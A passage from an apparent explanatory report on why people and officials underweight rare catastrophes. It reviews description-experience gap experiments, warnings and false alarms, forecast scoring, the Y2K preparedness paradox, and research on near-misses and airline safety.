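Few precautions remove a danger completely. A levee that halves the risk of flooding, for example, leaves officials with a choice between two risks, the kind of problem in which the gap was small. But Wulff and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks there partly because both options can contain rare events whose effects cancel out. With a levee they would not cancel, because underweighting the flood both with and without the levee shrinks its apparent benefit. Suppose the levee costs 1 unit a year and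 cuts the annual chance of losing 300 units from 1% to 0.5%. It saves 1.5 units a year on average, so it is worth building. An official who treats these probabilities as 0.2% and 0.1% will value it at only 0.3 units a year and turn it down. The average gap for problems with two risky options may therefore understate what happens in a case like this.

### When people have seen enough

Small samples accounted for roughly half of the gap on the six problems Hau and colleagues tested, since the rest remained when people saw many more outcomes. When they paid people ten times as much, the median number of draws rose from 11 to 33 and the average gap fell from 27 points to about 13. When they then required 100 draws from each person, the gap was about 15 points.

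Other methods gave less consistent answers. Wulff and colleagues collected 11 results from experiments that reduced or removed sampling error, for instance by making people draw every ball from an urn. The gaps ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points and averaged 14.8. These experiments used different problems from the full collection, so subtracting one average from the other would not show how much of the gap is due to small samples. Wulff and colleagues also compared choices from description with trials in which people happened to see roughly the true odds. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough trials. They conclude that sampling error is the largest cause but not the only one.

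One possible explanation for the rest is recency, the tendency to rely on the latest outcomes. A rare event is seldom among the last few draws, so recency would reduce its influence even in a long sample. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half predicted only 59%. Wulff and colleagues found that later studies disagreed because some let people decide when to stop drawing and others fixed the number of draws. Recency appeared when people chose when to stop, but early and late outcomes counted equally when the number was fixed. This may be because people stop once they have decided, so the last few draws agree with their choice. Officials do not choose when their years of experience end, so recency among people who choose when to stop is weak evidence that officials give too much weight to recent years.

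*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) summarizes research in which every choice had consequences and people took a rare event less seriously just after it had happened. Their sensitivity to the event was lowest about three trials later, peaked after 12 to 15 trials, and then faded. This doesn't fit the common assumption that alarm is greatest right after a shock and then declines steadily, but a trial in these experiments takes seconds and may have little in common with a year in government.

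Making choices repeatedly, with money at stake each time, may itself lower the weight of rare events. Camilleri and Newell (2011), in *Description- versus experience-based choice*, compared all three ways of learning with written odds, using 120 students in Sydney and problems that each had a safe option. Everyone who learned from experience made 100 draws, so their samples were close to the true odds. The researchers then counted how often people chose the option that looks better to someone who underweights rare events:

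| How people learned the odds | Chose the option that underweighting favours |
|---|---|
| Reading them | 37.5% |
| Free sampling | 51.9% |
| Partial feedback | 76.3% |
| Full feedback | 75.0% |

With 100 draws, people who sampled freely no longer clearly underweighted rare events, but people who received either kind of feedback did. Those with full feedback could learn about the other button without giving up earnings, yet they underweighted rare events as much as those with partial feedback. This suggests that the conflict between learning and earning was not the main cause. Camilleri and Newell suspect inertia, since people who must make many choices in a row tend to repeat the last one regardless of its outcome.

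Partial feedback can also make rare events weigh too much. Someone who suffers a bad outcome may stop choosing that option and never find out how rare the outcome was. Researchers call this the hot-stove effect, and Camilleri and Newell saw signs of it in one of the problems where the rare outcome was a loss. A hospital that drops a drug after a single severe reaction could overestimate the danger for years. Whether officials neglect a hazard or overreact to it may therefore depend on whether it has hurt them before.

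Of the experiments described so far, this one is probably the best guide to how officials choose, because it separates the effect of choosing repeatedly from the effect of seeing too little. But it was small, and its participants knew about the odds only from what they had seen.

### Less weight than what?

Some researchers deny that people underweight rare events. Soon after the 2004 experiment, Craig Fox and Liat Hadar reanalysed its data, replacing the true odds with the frequencies each student had seen. According to Hau and colleagues, ordinary prospect theory, in which people overweight rare events, then predicted 69% of individual choices. On this view, experience can show people a frequency that differs from the true odds, but it doesn't change how they treat a rare event.

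*An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2022) is the most careful test of this idea. It asked 198 people to value gambles on virtual decks of cards, in which the colour of a card determined the prize. One group read the percentages of each colour. A second group turned over all 40 cards in the deck, knew that this was the whole deck, and had an on-screen record of the cards. The other three groups had less information than the second. One had no record, another had the record but didn't know that it covered the whole deck, and the last saw only 18 cards, too few to match the true percentages.

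Taken together, the groups that turned over cards differed from the group that read percentages by 9.35 points, close to the average that Wulff and colleagues had found. When Cubitt and colleagues tested each cause separately, only seeing too few of the rare cards had a significant effect. People who saw the whole deck generally overweighted rare events, as did people who read the odds.

Cubitt and colleagues hesitate to conclude that nothing else matters, because each of the other changes also moved choices slightly in the expected direction. People without the on-screen record gave a 2.5% chance of a prize less weight than people who had read the odds, even though they had seen every card. Imperfect memory, or reluctance to trust it, may explain this. The experiment also involved no losses. The worst outcome was missing a £16 prize, so the experiment tests how people treat disasters less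 directly than the insurance problem does.

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare the weight people give a rare event with either its true probability or the frequency they saw. Suppose the true risk is 10%, a woman sees the loss once in 25 draws, and she chooses as if the risk were 6%. She overweights the loss relative to the 4% she saw but underweights it relative to the true 10%. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, point out that both can happen at once. When Wulff and colleagues reviewed analyses of how people weight the frequencies they have seen, 12 reported underweighting, 17 reported overweighting, and three found neither or were inconclusive.

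For public safety, the comparison with the true hazard matters more. Officials may give generous weight to the floods they happened to see and still underestimate how often their town will flood. But the dispute does affect what might help, because a fuller record should fix the problem if a thin record is the only cause, but only part of it if repeated choices also dull people's response.

### The uncertainty in a sample

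People learn less from a sample, even an accurate one, than from a stated probability. *Sample decisions with description and experience* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2022) gives the example of a manager who can keep an old product that earns $2 million or launch a new one that earns $12 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If she knows that the chance of success is 20%, the new product is worth $2.4 million on average, and she can be sure it is the better bet on average. If she knows only that one out of five similar launches succeeded, she can't be sure, because the new product is better only if its true chance of success is above 16.7%. If she starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, as in Laplace's rule, there is a 26% chance that the true rate is lower than that, so she has a reason to hesitate even if she doesn't neglect rare events.

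To measure how much this matters, Klingebiel and Zhu added a third group to the usual two. Its members read a record of someone else's draws, so they had to infer the odds, like the people who sampled, but did not experience the draws. In two experiments, with 214 students and 299 online workers, about a third of the gap came from having to infer the odds and about two thirds from drawing the sample oneself. The second part was not quite statistically significant, so the split is uncertain.

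The main analysis also left out every choice made before the participant had seen both possible outcomes, because people can't weight the frequency of an outcome they haven't seen. This is sensible for gambles on a screen, but most officials who deal with rare catastrophes have never seen one, so the analysis leaves out the participants whose position is most like that of the officials.

People may think a safe option is less safe than the researchers intended. Someone who has just found two outcomes behind one button may suspect that the other button also hides a second outcome. A choice that looks like neglect of a real rare event may then be a response to an imagined one. He and Dai (2022), in *Context-dependent outcome expectation contributes to experience-based risky choice*, propose that such expectations contribute to the gap.

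Recent work adds evidence that the effect of experience varies. In *The Experience-Experience Gap* (2025), people learned about chests of prizes in two different tasks. In one, they preferred chests with occasional large prizes to chests with occasional poor ones, much as people do when they read the odds. In the other, where they learned through repeated choices, this preference disappeared or reversed. An exploratory analysis in the paper suggests that this difference depends on whether a task lets people learn the full range of outcomes. Tiede and colleagues found that the effect of experience also depends on the alternative. When people chose between one option they had read about and another they had sampled, they weighted the probabilities of both in the same way. An official comparing a familiar policy with a new one known only from a report might also weight the probabilities of both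 in the same way.

### From a 10% risk to a 1% risk

Hertwig and colleagues counted an outcome as rare if its probability was 20% or less, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. The rarest outcome in their six problems was a prize with a probability of 2.5%, and the rarest loss had a probability of 10%. A disaster with a 10% chance of happening each year would strike during about a third of four-year terms, and few people would call it rare. The catastrophes that governments worry about most have annual probabilities of 1% or much less.

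With seven draws, 48% of people never see an event that has a 10% chance of occurring on each draw, and 93% never see one that has a 1% chance. It is less clear how people would choose at 1%. Wulff and colleagues found larger gaps for rarer outcomes when one option was safe, which suggests that the effect could be stronger at 1%, but most of the experiments used much higher probabilities. At the extreme, people may ignore the rare event completely, which De Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2014) call the "Black Swan effect" in *Beware of black swans*.

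In many of the experiments, a student who drew only zeros did not know that a loss of 32 was possible, whereas a minister who has never seen a tsunami still knows that they happen. Klingebiel and Zhu report that studies that told people the possible outcomes, but not the odds, found little underweighting and sometimes found overweighting. The strongest results from free sampling may therefore overstate how much people underweight familiar disasters, and be a better guide to dangers that nobody has thought of.

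The stakes were also tiny. A point was worth 2 cents at the Technion, so the large loss in the insurance problem came to 64 cents. Across the pooled studies, Wulff and colleagues found no sign that paying people according to their choices changed the gap. The tenfold increase in stakes in Basel did shrink it, apparently because people looked at more outcomes before choosing. An official with far more to lose might also look for more outcomes, but would have to find them in other places or older records because new ones take years to accumulate.

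There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, and it is harder to interpret. Hau and colleagues cite a study in which residents of an area of Israel with repeated terrorist attacks took more risks than foreign tourists who knew of the attacks only from descriptions. This fits the experiments, but residents also had homes and jobs there, and tourists could easily go elsewhere. Hau and colleagues also note that people tend not to insure against rare but severe events unless the law requires it, even when brochures give them the facts. North Atlantic hurricanes caused about $165 billion of damage in 2005, only half of which was insured. Some owners may have discounted a danger they had never experienced, but others may have found the premiums too high or expected the government to help.

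## What happens to warnings and forecasts when nothing follows

An official responsible for a dam has an engineer's estimate of the annual hazard and a run of years in which the dam has held. If the estimate is sound, a few quiet years should hardly change what the official does. Yet in experiments, people who are told the odds and then watch outcomes tend to let the outcomes guide their choices.

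### Stated odds alongside experience

Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, and only 20% gambled. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, contrasts this with a later experiment in which people knew the odds and chose 25 times between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They gambled 49% of the time before seeing any outcomes and 65% of the time after five rounds of seeing the result of each option. Both options lose the same amount on average, so neither choice was a mistake. Erev attributes the shift to people relying on small samples of past experience, which usually contain no rare event, even when they know the odds.

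Yechiam, Barron and Erev (2005), in *The role of personal experience in contributing to different patterns of response*, compared how Israelis and foreign tourists responded to the wave of terrorist attacks that began in September 2000. Israelis had both news reports and their own uneventful outings to draw on, while most of the tourists had only the reports. In October 2000, hotel stays fell by almost 60% among foreigners and about 10% among Israelis. A year later, foreigners' stays were down 80% and Israelis' were up 20%, although attacks had killed people every month. In a telephone survey of 152 Haifa residents, 40% said they had planned to eat out less, but 42% of those had dropped the plan, after about a month on average.

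Residents had other reasons to go out, such as cheaper hotels and a wish to show solidarity, so Yechiam and colleagues ran an experiment with 78 students who all knew the odds. One option nearly always cost 2 agorot (less than half a US cent). The other nearly always cost 1 but had a 0.5% chance of costing 200. Students who divided 100 choices between the two in advance, without seeing outcomes, gave 42% to the riskier option. The 24 students who chose one round at a time and saw each result took it 69% of the time, although their first choices were about as cautious as the others' and only four of them ever suffered the large loss.

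*Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description* (Lejarraga and Gonzalez, 2011) compared people who had the odds, the outcomes or both. Those with both chose much like those who had only the outcomes, which suggests that they neglected the odds once they had feedback. This may not hold for every kind of decision. *Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience* (2018) reports that a description's influence depends on the task's complexity, but doesn't simply rise or fall as the task gets harder.

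The riskier option in the student experiment cost slightly less on average (1.995 agorot a round against 2.03), so the students who came to prefer it were not necessarily making a mistake. A computer game about choosing where to live is a better test of whether people take bad risks. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) pooled seven experiments in which 841 students each chose a house in one of three villages 400 times. One village was safe. In the other two, a house earned more in ordinary rounds but had a 0.9% chance of being destroyed in each round, and a panel on the screen displayed the risks throughout. For half the game, the risky villages paid 25% less on average than the safe one. Students still chose them 48% of the time, down from 59% when all three villages paid the same on average. The experiments had no group that saw only the panel, so they cannot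 show how much of this risk-taking came from experience.

The game's designers first used it to test whether more news of disasters makes people more careful. Some players learned only about disasters that hit their own house or village, while others learned about those in every village. Ben Newell, one of the researchers, reported through UNSW (2015) that the players with the most information took the most risks, apparently because the information reminded them that the risky villages were usually fine. The same group later repeated the comparison in a preregistered study of 242 people, and Liang and colleagues report that the effect did not appear.

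Recent experiments raise doubts about whether people learn from the outcomes at all. Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, ran seven experiments with 540 people who knew the odds. Feedback made them take more risks, but when they knew in advance that it was coming, the increase usually began with the first choice, before they had seen any result. Nasioulas and colleagues attribute this to curiosity when people would see only the result of their own choice, and to fear of regret when they would also see what the other option paid. An official who expects to find out every year whether the flood money was needed might fear regretting spending it, since in most years it won't be needed. But most of these gambles offered gains, with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, so they are a weak guide to rare disasters. In the 2005 experiment,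 the students' first choices were no riskier than those of the group without feedback, which fits learning from outcomes better than a reaction to expected feedback.

In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2024) found that people underweighted rare events less when the outcomes were extreme. The catastrophes that worry governments are extreme, so experiments with moderate losses may overstate how much officials discount them.

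### Warnings that arrive after safe experience

In 1995, US regulators ordered a prominent warning for cisapride, a drug for stomach complaints. Use among new patients fell by 17%, while use among existing patients rose by 2%. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, cite this as a possible sign that warnings work less well on people who have already taken a risk without harm. The difference could also have arisen because existing patients knew the drug helped them, so the researchers tested the idea in the laboratory.

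Participants chose 100 times between two buttons. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15 instead. Half the participants read a warning that stated this risk before they started. The other half read it after 50 choices, with a note that it had been true all along. The table shows how often each group chose the risky button in the last 50 choices, when everyone had read the warning.

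| What participants saw after each choice | Warned at the start | Warned after 50 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of their own button | 44% | 63% |
| Payoffs of both buttons | 53% | 80% |
| Payoffs of both, with any $15 loss delayed to the end | 46% | 71% |

The difference in the top row falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the other two meet it. The first two rows leave out the few participants who saw the $15 loss. Everyone in the table had therefore read the same warning and seen no disaster, and the order should have made no difference. Fifty safe rounds also provide almost no evidence about a 1-in-1,000 risk, since there is a 95% chance of getting through them unharmed. Expecting feedback cannot explain the result either, because both groups received it from the start.

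Barron and colleagues trace the difference to two causes. People gave more weight to a warning if they read it before they began choosing, and people who were used to pressing the risky button kept pressing it. The researchers estimate that the extra weight accounts for 70–90% of the effect and habit for the rest. In a separate experiment, where people read the full odds and payoffs but saw no outcomes, only about a quarter preferred the risky button. The early warning therefore seems to have brought people closer to what they would have chosen from a written description, even though the risky button paid slightly more on average.

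A new minister has usually watched the quiet years without having to make decisions about the danger. Barron and colleagues tested a similar situation by having participants watch 50 rounds of outcomes before making any choices. In this setup, the timing of the warning made no significant difference, and even participants who read it at the start later chose the risky button 77% of the time. If officials behave the same way, a warning will do the most good if it arrives as they begin making decisions, and an earlier briefing may have lost its effect by then.

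Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* describes a similar pattern with product labels, a "familiarity effect" in which people who feel familiar with a product are less likely to notice its warnings or comply with them. However, feeling familiar with a product has little to do with how much someone has used it, so safe experience cannot be the whole cause of the effect.

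### Crying wolf

The warnings in these experiments were true, and participants had no reason to distrust them. When a siren sounds and no storm comes, people may also start to doubt whoever sounded it. The false-alarm effect is the tendency to respond less to warnings after earlier ones were followed by nothing. The classic work on it is *Cry Wolf* (1984), by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. He told volunteers to expect a painful electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear at the second threat.

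The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory concerns tornadoes. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the proportion varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to study tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings, so some unmeasured difference between the areas could also be responsible.

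Surveys of residents have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms make people less likely to protect themselves. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such relationship in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Residents there thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. In both studies, people's impressions of how often false alarms occurred were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. The actual rate therefore seems unlikely to have reduced their trust in warnings, although a high rate might still affect habits, such as whether neighbours go to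 the basement.

Breznitz's volunteers were certain to notice the false alarm, because they were waiting for a shock that the same person had threatened minutes before. But a tornado warning covers a large area, and a resident who sees only rain may not know whether a tornado touched down ten miles away. The time and money needed to respond might matter too, since sheltering in a basement takes minutes, while leaving the coast before a hurricane can take days and cost hundreds of dollars. Yet Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, surveyed people in the Carolinas who had faced two hurricanes in one summer, and found that the earlier false alarm played little part in whether they left for the later storm. It may have helped that people can follow a hurricane on television and see that it missed them because it turned.

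Officials resemble Breznitz's volunteers in some ways. They know which agency sent the warning, they remember what they spent because of it, and their critics will remind them if nothing happened. So the weak results from tornado surveys don't show that false alarms have no effect on officials. But unlike a volunteer waiting for a shock, an official can ask the forecasters why nothing happened.

A high rate of false alarms can be sensible. Suppose it costs a town $1,000 to salt its roads and $5,000 if they freeze untreated. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above 20%. If the town salts on nights when the chance is just over 20%, nearly four in five of those decisions will look unnecessary the next morning.

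In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants used temperature forecasts and a computer's advice to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. They followed the advice less when it had produced more false alarms, but the effect was modest. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly improve their decisions, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast did. Someone who reads "30% chance of ice" expects most such nights to stay above freezing, and has less reason to feel misled when they do.

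### When a 5% forecast is wrong

A forecaster who gives an event a 5% chance expects it not to happen. If twenty independent events each have a 5% chance, one will happen on average, and there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none will. A critic who says that a warning about a pandemic or AI has failed needs to know what probability the forecaster gave, and by what date. If the event hasn't happened by then, that is strong evidence against a forecast of 90% but very weak evidence against one of 5%.

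When forecasters are scored over a short period in which the event never happens, whoever gave it the lowest probability scores best. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. When the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 and a forecast of zero scores 0. If the event happens once in twenty tries, forecasting 5% each time gives a total of 0.95, while forecasting zero gives 1. The better forecaster therefore wins by a small margin, and only after the event has occurred.

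For rare catastrophes, checking a forecast against outcomes can take longer than a career. A forecaster who assesses one dam every year for thirty years will probably never see it fail, whether its chance of failing each year is 1% or 0.1%.

A weather service can check its forecasts because it makes thousands of them. An agency could check its own by pooling its estimates for many hazards. If it gave each of fifty unrelated dams a 1% chance of failing each year, it would expect about 15 failures in thirty years if the estimates were right, and one or two if they were ten times too high. The count would show whether its engineers exaggerate in general, but not whether they were right about a particular dam. Pooling is harder for pandemics or wars, which are fewer and less alike, and impossible when officials are warned only that something "could" happen.

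### The preparedness paradox and the Year 2000 problem

People who shelter from a tornado can learn afterwards whether it came, because sheltering doesn't change its path. Other precautions remove the danger itself, which leads to the preparedness paradox: successful prevention can look like a response to a false alarm, because the disaster doesn't happen and the only visible result is the money spent.

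The standard example is the Year 2000 computer problem. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, and many programs would have read "00" as 1900. Banks, utilities and governments spent years finding and repairing the affected code, at an estimated worldwide cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. When 1 January 2000 passed with only scattered failures, many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

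The quiet night was poor evidence for that conclusion. Suppose an official had thought it equally likely that the threat was serious or exaggerated. If it was serious, a country had a 60% chance of major failures without repairs and a 5% chance with them. If it was exaggerated, the chance was 2% either way. After repairs and a quiet night, the official should lower the chance that the threat was serious only from 50% to 49%, because repairs made a quiet night likely even if the threat was serious. A quiet night in a country that had made no repairs should lower it to 29%.

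In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money spent preparing for the Y2K bug had been wasted. Countries that did far less than the United States, Britain or Australia had few serious problems, and so did the many small businesses and schools that had hardly prepared.

Places that spent little on Y2K repairs are an imperfect comparison, because they often relied less on computers and could use software that American and European companies had already paid to correct. They could also fix systems after they failed, which is a reasonable plan for a school's accounts but not for a power station. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who had worked on the problem, argued in a 2017 lecture, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, that the danger was real and that the work had averted it.

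Some of the faults that slipped through did real harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The case shows that the fault could matter in an important system, but it doesn't show that thousands of similar errors would have brought down a country's banks or power supply. Repairing critical systems seems well justified, and Quiggin's evidence is strongest against the expensive practice of checking everything to the same standard.

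Before making any repairs, engineers could also set a test computer's clock forward to 2000 and see whether its programs failed. Records of those tests would be better evidence of how much the repairs prevented than the calm after the date changed, provided they distinguished failures that would have stopped a service from those that would only have printed the wrong date.

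## Why near-misses are read as signs of resilience

In a series of experiments that began in 2008, people who knew about a near-miss often took more risks than people who had never heard of it. Yet officials should learn more from a near-miss than from a forecast storm that never forms, which teaches them little about how well their town would have coped. In a near-miss the danger was real, and officials can often find out how close it came and how much of the escape was luck.

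### Praise for a lucky outcome

Dillon and Tinsley first tested how people judge a manager whose project survives by luck. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated the manager of a space mission that ended in success, a near-miss or failure. In the story participants read, as Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen describe it in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, the manager was short of time and skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. In the near-miss version, the flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft could still send back its data because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In the failure version, the sun was in the wrong position and the mission failed.

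Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near-miss as after the success, and clearly lower after the failure. This is outcome bias, judging a decision by its result instead of the risk taken. The manager made the same decisions in every version and could not control the position of the sun, so anyone judging only the decisions should have rated the manager the same after the near-miss as after the failure. Unlike the success, the near-miss and the failure also showed that the flaw was real.

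An organization that judges its managers this way loses a chance to learn. Suppose the sun is in a favourable position half the time. If the agency investigates every malfunction, it has an even chance of finding the flaw before it causes a mission to fail. If it investigates only failures, it can't find the flaw until it has lost a spacecraft. The lucky manager earns a good reputation and has no reason to stop skipping investigations.

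### Felt risk and calculated risk

Dillon and Tinsley then studied how people act after a near-miss. Participants decided each day how to operate a simulated Mars rover, knowing that some choices could damage its wheels. In one of the experiments, the screens published with the paper show that both groups read the same data on past failures, but one group's page ended with an extra paragraph about near-misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

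People who knew about the near-misses felt that driving was less risky, but they did not lower the probability they gave to a failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore concluded that a lower estimate of the danger did not explain the drivers' decisions. Lowering the estimate could have been sensible, because a rover that has survived several storms may be tougher than its engineers thought.

A team that drives a rover through a storm without damage might remember the day as a success, so the next storm would feel less threatening. The team might accept a table that puts the chance of a broken wheel at 30% and still drive. Dillon and Tinsley suspect that people calculate probability by applying rules to numbers but sense danger through association, and a storm that did no harm has pleasant associations. A doctor who can state the risk of infection but still takes blood without gloves may be doing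 something similar.

In *Close encounters*, Dillon thinks that harmless near-misses mainly change people's sense of how bad a disaster would be, rather than how likely it is. On this account, an official could accept that a levee has a 1% chance of failing this year but expect flooded basements rather than deaths, so repeating the 1% figure would do little good.

Pride may also play a part. Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or Failures?* (2012) quotes Tinsley's view that people protect their egos by crediting past events to their own control instead of chance. This fits a driver who swerves back into lane just in time and concludes that he is a very good driver. It can't be the whole explanation, because people also relax after hurricanes turn away, which they have no control over.

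### Hurricanes, a cruise and an oil rig

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) report two studies in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. In the first, people who had information about earlier near-misses were less likely to say they would buy flood insurance. The effect appeared both in the general public and in people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters, whom Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes as professional risk experts. Knowing a lot about risk was therefore not enough to prevent it.

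The second study was about whether to evacuate before a hurricane. This time the researchers varied the stated probability of damage, and near-miss information still had a strong effect, so a lack of better information than past storms does not fully explain why people relaxed.

In the 2012 experiments by Tinsley and colleagues, the effect of a near-miss depended on how people interpreted it. "Resilient" near-misses, seen as disasters that did not occur, made people bolder, while "vulnerable" ones, seen as disasters that almost occurred, made them more careful. This happened in all three situations the researchers used: a household deciding whether to leave before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and a deep-water oil rig with a storm approaching. The participants had different amounts of real experience with such hazards.

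According to Dillon, evidence of harm switches people from one interpretation to the other. If a hurricane leaves a family's house untouched, they will probably think of the house as safe. If the same storm drops a tree where they usually park the car, but they had parked elsewhere that night, they are more likely to think about what would have happened had they been in the car when the tree fell. The family is unhurt and the car is undamaged in both cases.

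Sandman (2014), a risk-communication consultant, summarizes research showing that people take substantially fewer precautions after near-misses they see as signs of resilience, while near-misses they see as signs of vulnerability leave them about as cautious as if they had heard of none. Seeing a near-miss as a sign of vulnerability therefore seems mostly to prevent false reassurance. An agency that publicizes how close a call was may restore the public's original level of concern, but it can't count on raising concern much higher.

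Sandman makes an exception for very frightening events, such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made many errors and the reactor was severely damaged, but very little radiation escaped and nobody died. Much of the public saw proof that nuclear power was dangerous, while the industry said the outcome showed how safe it was. Both sides had evidence, since the errors and damage showed that the plant was vulnerable and the lack of deaths showed that some of its protections had worked.

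The fallen tree also complicates the experiments, because it is evidence about the hazard as well as a cue. A family that finds a tree across its parking space learns that the trees on its street can come down in a storm. People who take more precautions after reading about such harm may partly be responding to that evidence. Resilient and vulnerable near-misses therefore differ in more than framing.

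Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014), in *Near-Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, measured how people had interpreted an event and what had shaped that interpretation, which they argue critically influences what people do next. But most officials make decisions in groups, and members of a cabinet may remember the same event differently, one as a lucky escape and another as a well-run response. Dillon notes that researchers do not yet know which view would prevail when such people share their experiences.

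### Failed attacks and fading concern

On Christmas Day 2009, a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with a bomb hidden in his underwear, but the bomb failed to explode properly. Such an event is hard to see as resilience, because the man meant to kill the passengers and a faulty device helped save them. One might expect people to stay worried for a long time.

*Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* (2014), which combines a field study with two laboratory experiments, finds that concern rises after a failed attack and then declines, much as it does after a successful one. As time passed, people thought similar attacks were less likely, partly because they came to believe that the original attempt had been further from succeeding.

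Some decline in concern may be reasonable, for example if airports have started checking for that kind of bomb. It is harder to justify the change in how close people thought the Detroit bomb had come to exploding, unless investigators discovered something new about it in the three years after the attempt. An official who waits until the following year's budget to respond may therefore remember the event as less serious than it was.

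Concern about terrorism in general faded more slowly than concern about one type of attack, and new attempts revived it. People also judged an attempt by comparing it with others they knew about, so two people could assess the same failed bomb differently if one compared it with the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the other with a previous bomb that had fizzled. In related work, CREATE's *Individuals' Responses to Near-Miss Events over Time*, a project page from a terrorism research centre at the University of Southern California, reports that participants largely discounted both the near-miss and luck's role in preventing casualties.

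How people read a near-miss also depends on their temperament. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a questionnaire, the Near-Miss Appraisal Scale, that measures a person's general tendency to see near-misses as signs of vulnerability or resilience. The researchers gave 21 questions to 298 people recruited online and kept the 10 that worked best. They compared the answers with established measures of willingness to take risks and of how far people feel in control of their lives, to check that the new scale measured something different. Scores on the scale also predicted how people would respond to a story about a near-miss disaster.

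If this tendency is stable, a government's reaction to a close call will depend partly on who is in office. But the test of the scale was undemanding, since it used answers to one set of written questions to predict answers to another. A minister who sees most near-misses as reassuring might still react strongly to a real one, especially if the press is asking how it happened.

### What airlines learned from near-misses

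Airlines are a good place to test these ideas outside the laboratory because they have many near-misses, keep records of them, and have strong reasons to avoid accidents. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Its statistical models were designed for counts of events and allowed for lasting differences between airlines, so that an airline would not appear to have learned more just because it had always been safe.

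Airlines became safer after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not become safer after near-misses that gave no clear warning. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from near-misses of a recognized type that people knew had caused accidents before. This resembles the effect of the fallen tree in the hurricane studies. Past accidents seem to make it easier to see how a harmless event could have ended badly.

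A near-miss can occur without any clear warning. In March 2000, the pilots of Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 approached Burbank, California, steeply and fast, in what pilots call a "slam dunk" landing. The plane ran off the end of a short runway, broke through a metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Such approaches had worked before. Investigators concluded that the same landing on a longer runway would probably not have ended in an accident. It might have looked like an ordinary arrival, and an airline would have had little reason to study it.

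These results are more encouraging than the experiments in one respect, because they show that organizations can learn from near-misses without first suffering a disaster of their own. They also support a weaker claim. Madsen and colleagues found that airlines failed to improve after near-misses that looked harmless, not that they became more reckless. The airlines might not have noticed those events. Regulators may also have intervened more often after near-misses of a recognized kind, which could explain some of the improvement.

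Aviation is also an unusually favourable case for noticing near-misses. Madsen told The Daily Universe, Brigham Young University's student newspaper, that airlines "are paying attention to near misses more than any other industry in the world" (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016). If even airlines overlook near-misses that look harmless, a ministry with fewer events and poorer records will probably overlook more.

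Even with good records, people can interpret the same event differently. Georgetown University describes a study of four airports with equipment that tracked aircraft on the ground. During one month, no two aircraft collided on the taxiways, but on 40 occasions two came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Near-collisions | Interactions between aircraft | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
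| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 1 in 10,800 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 1 in 12,100 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 1 in 18,600 |

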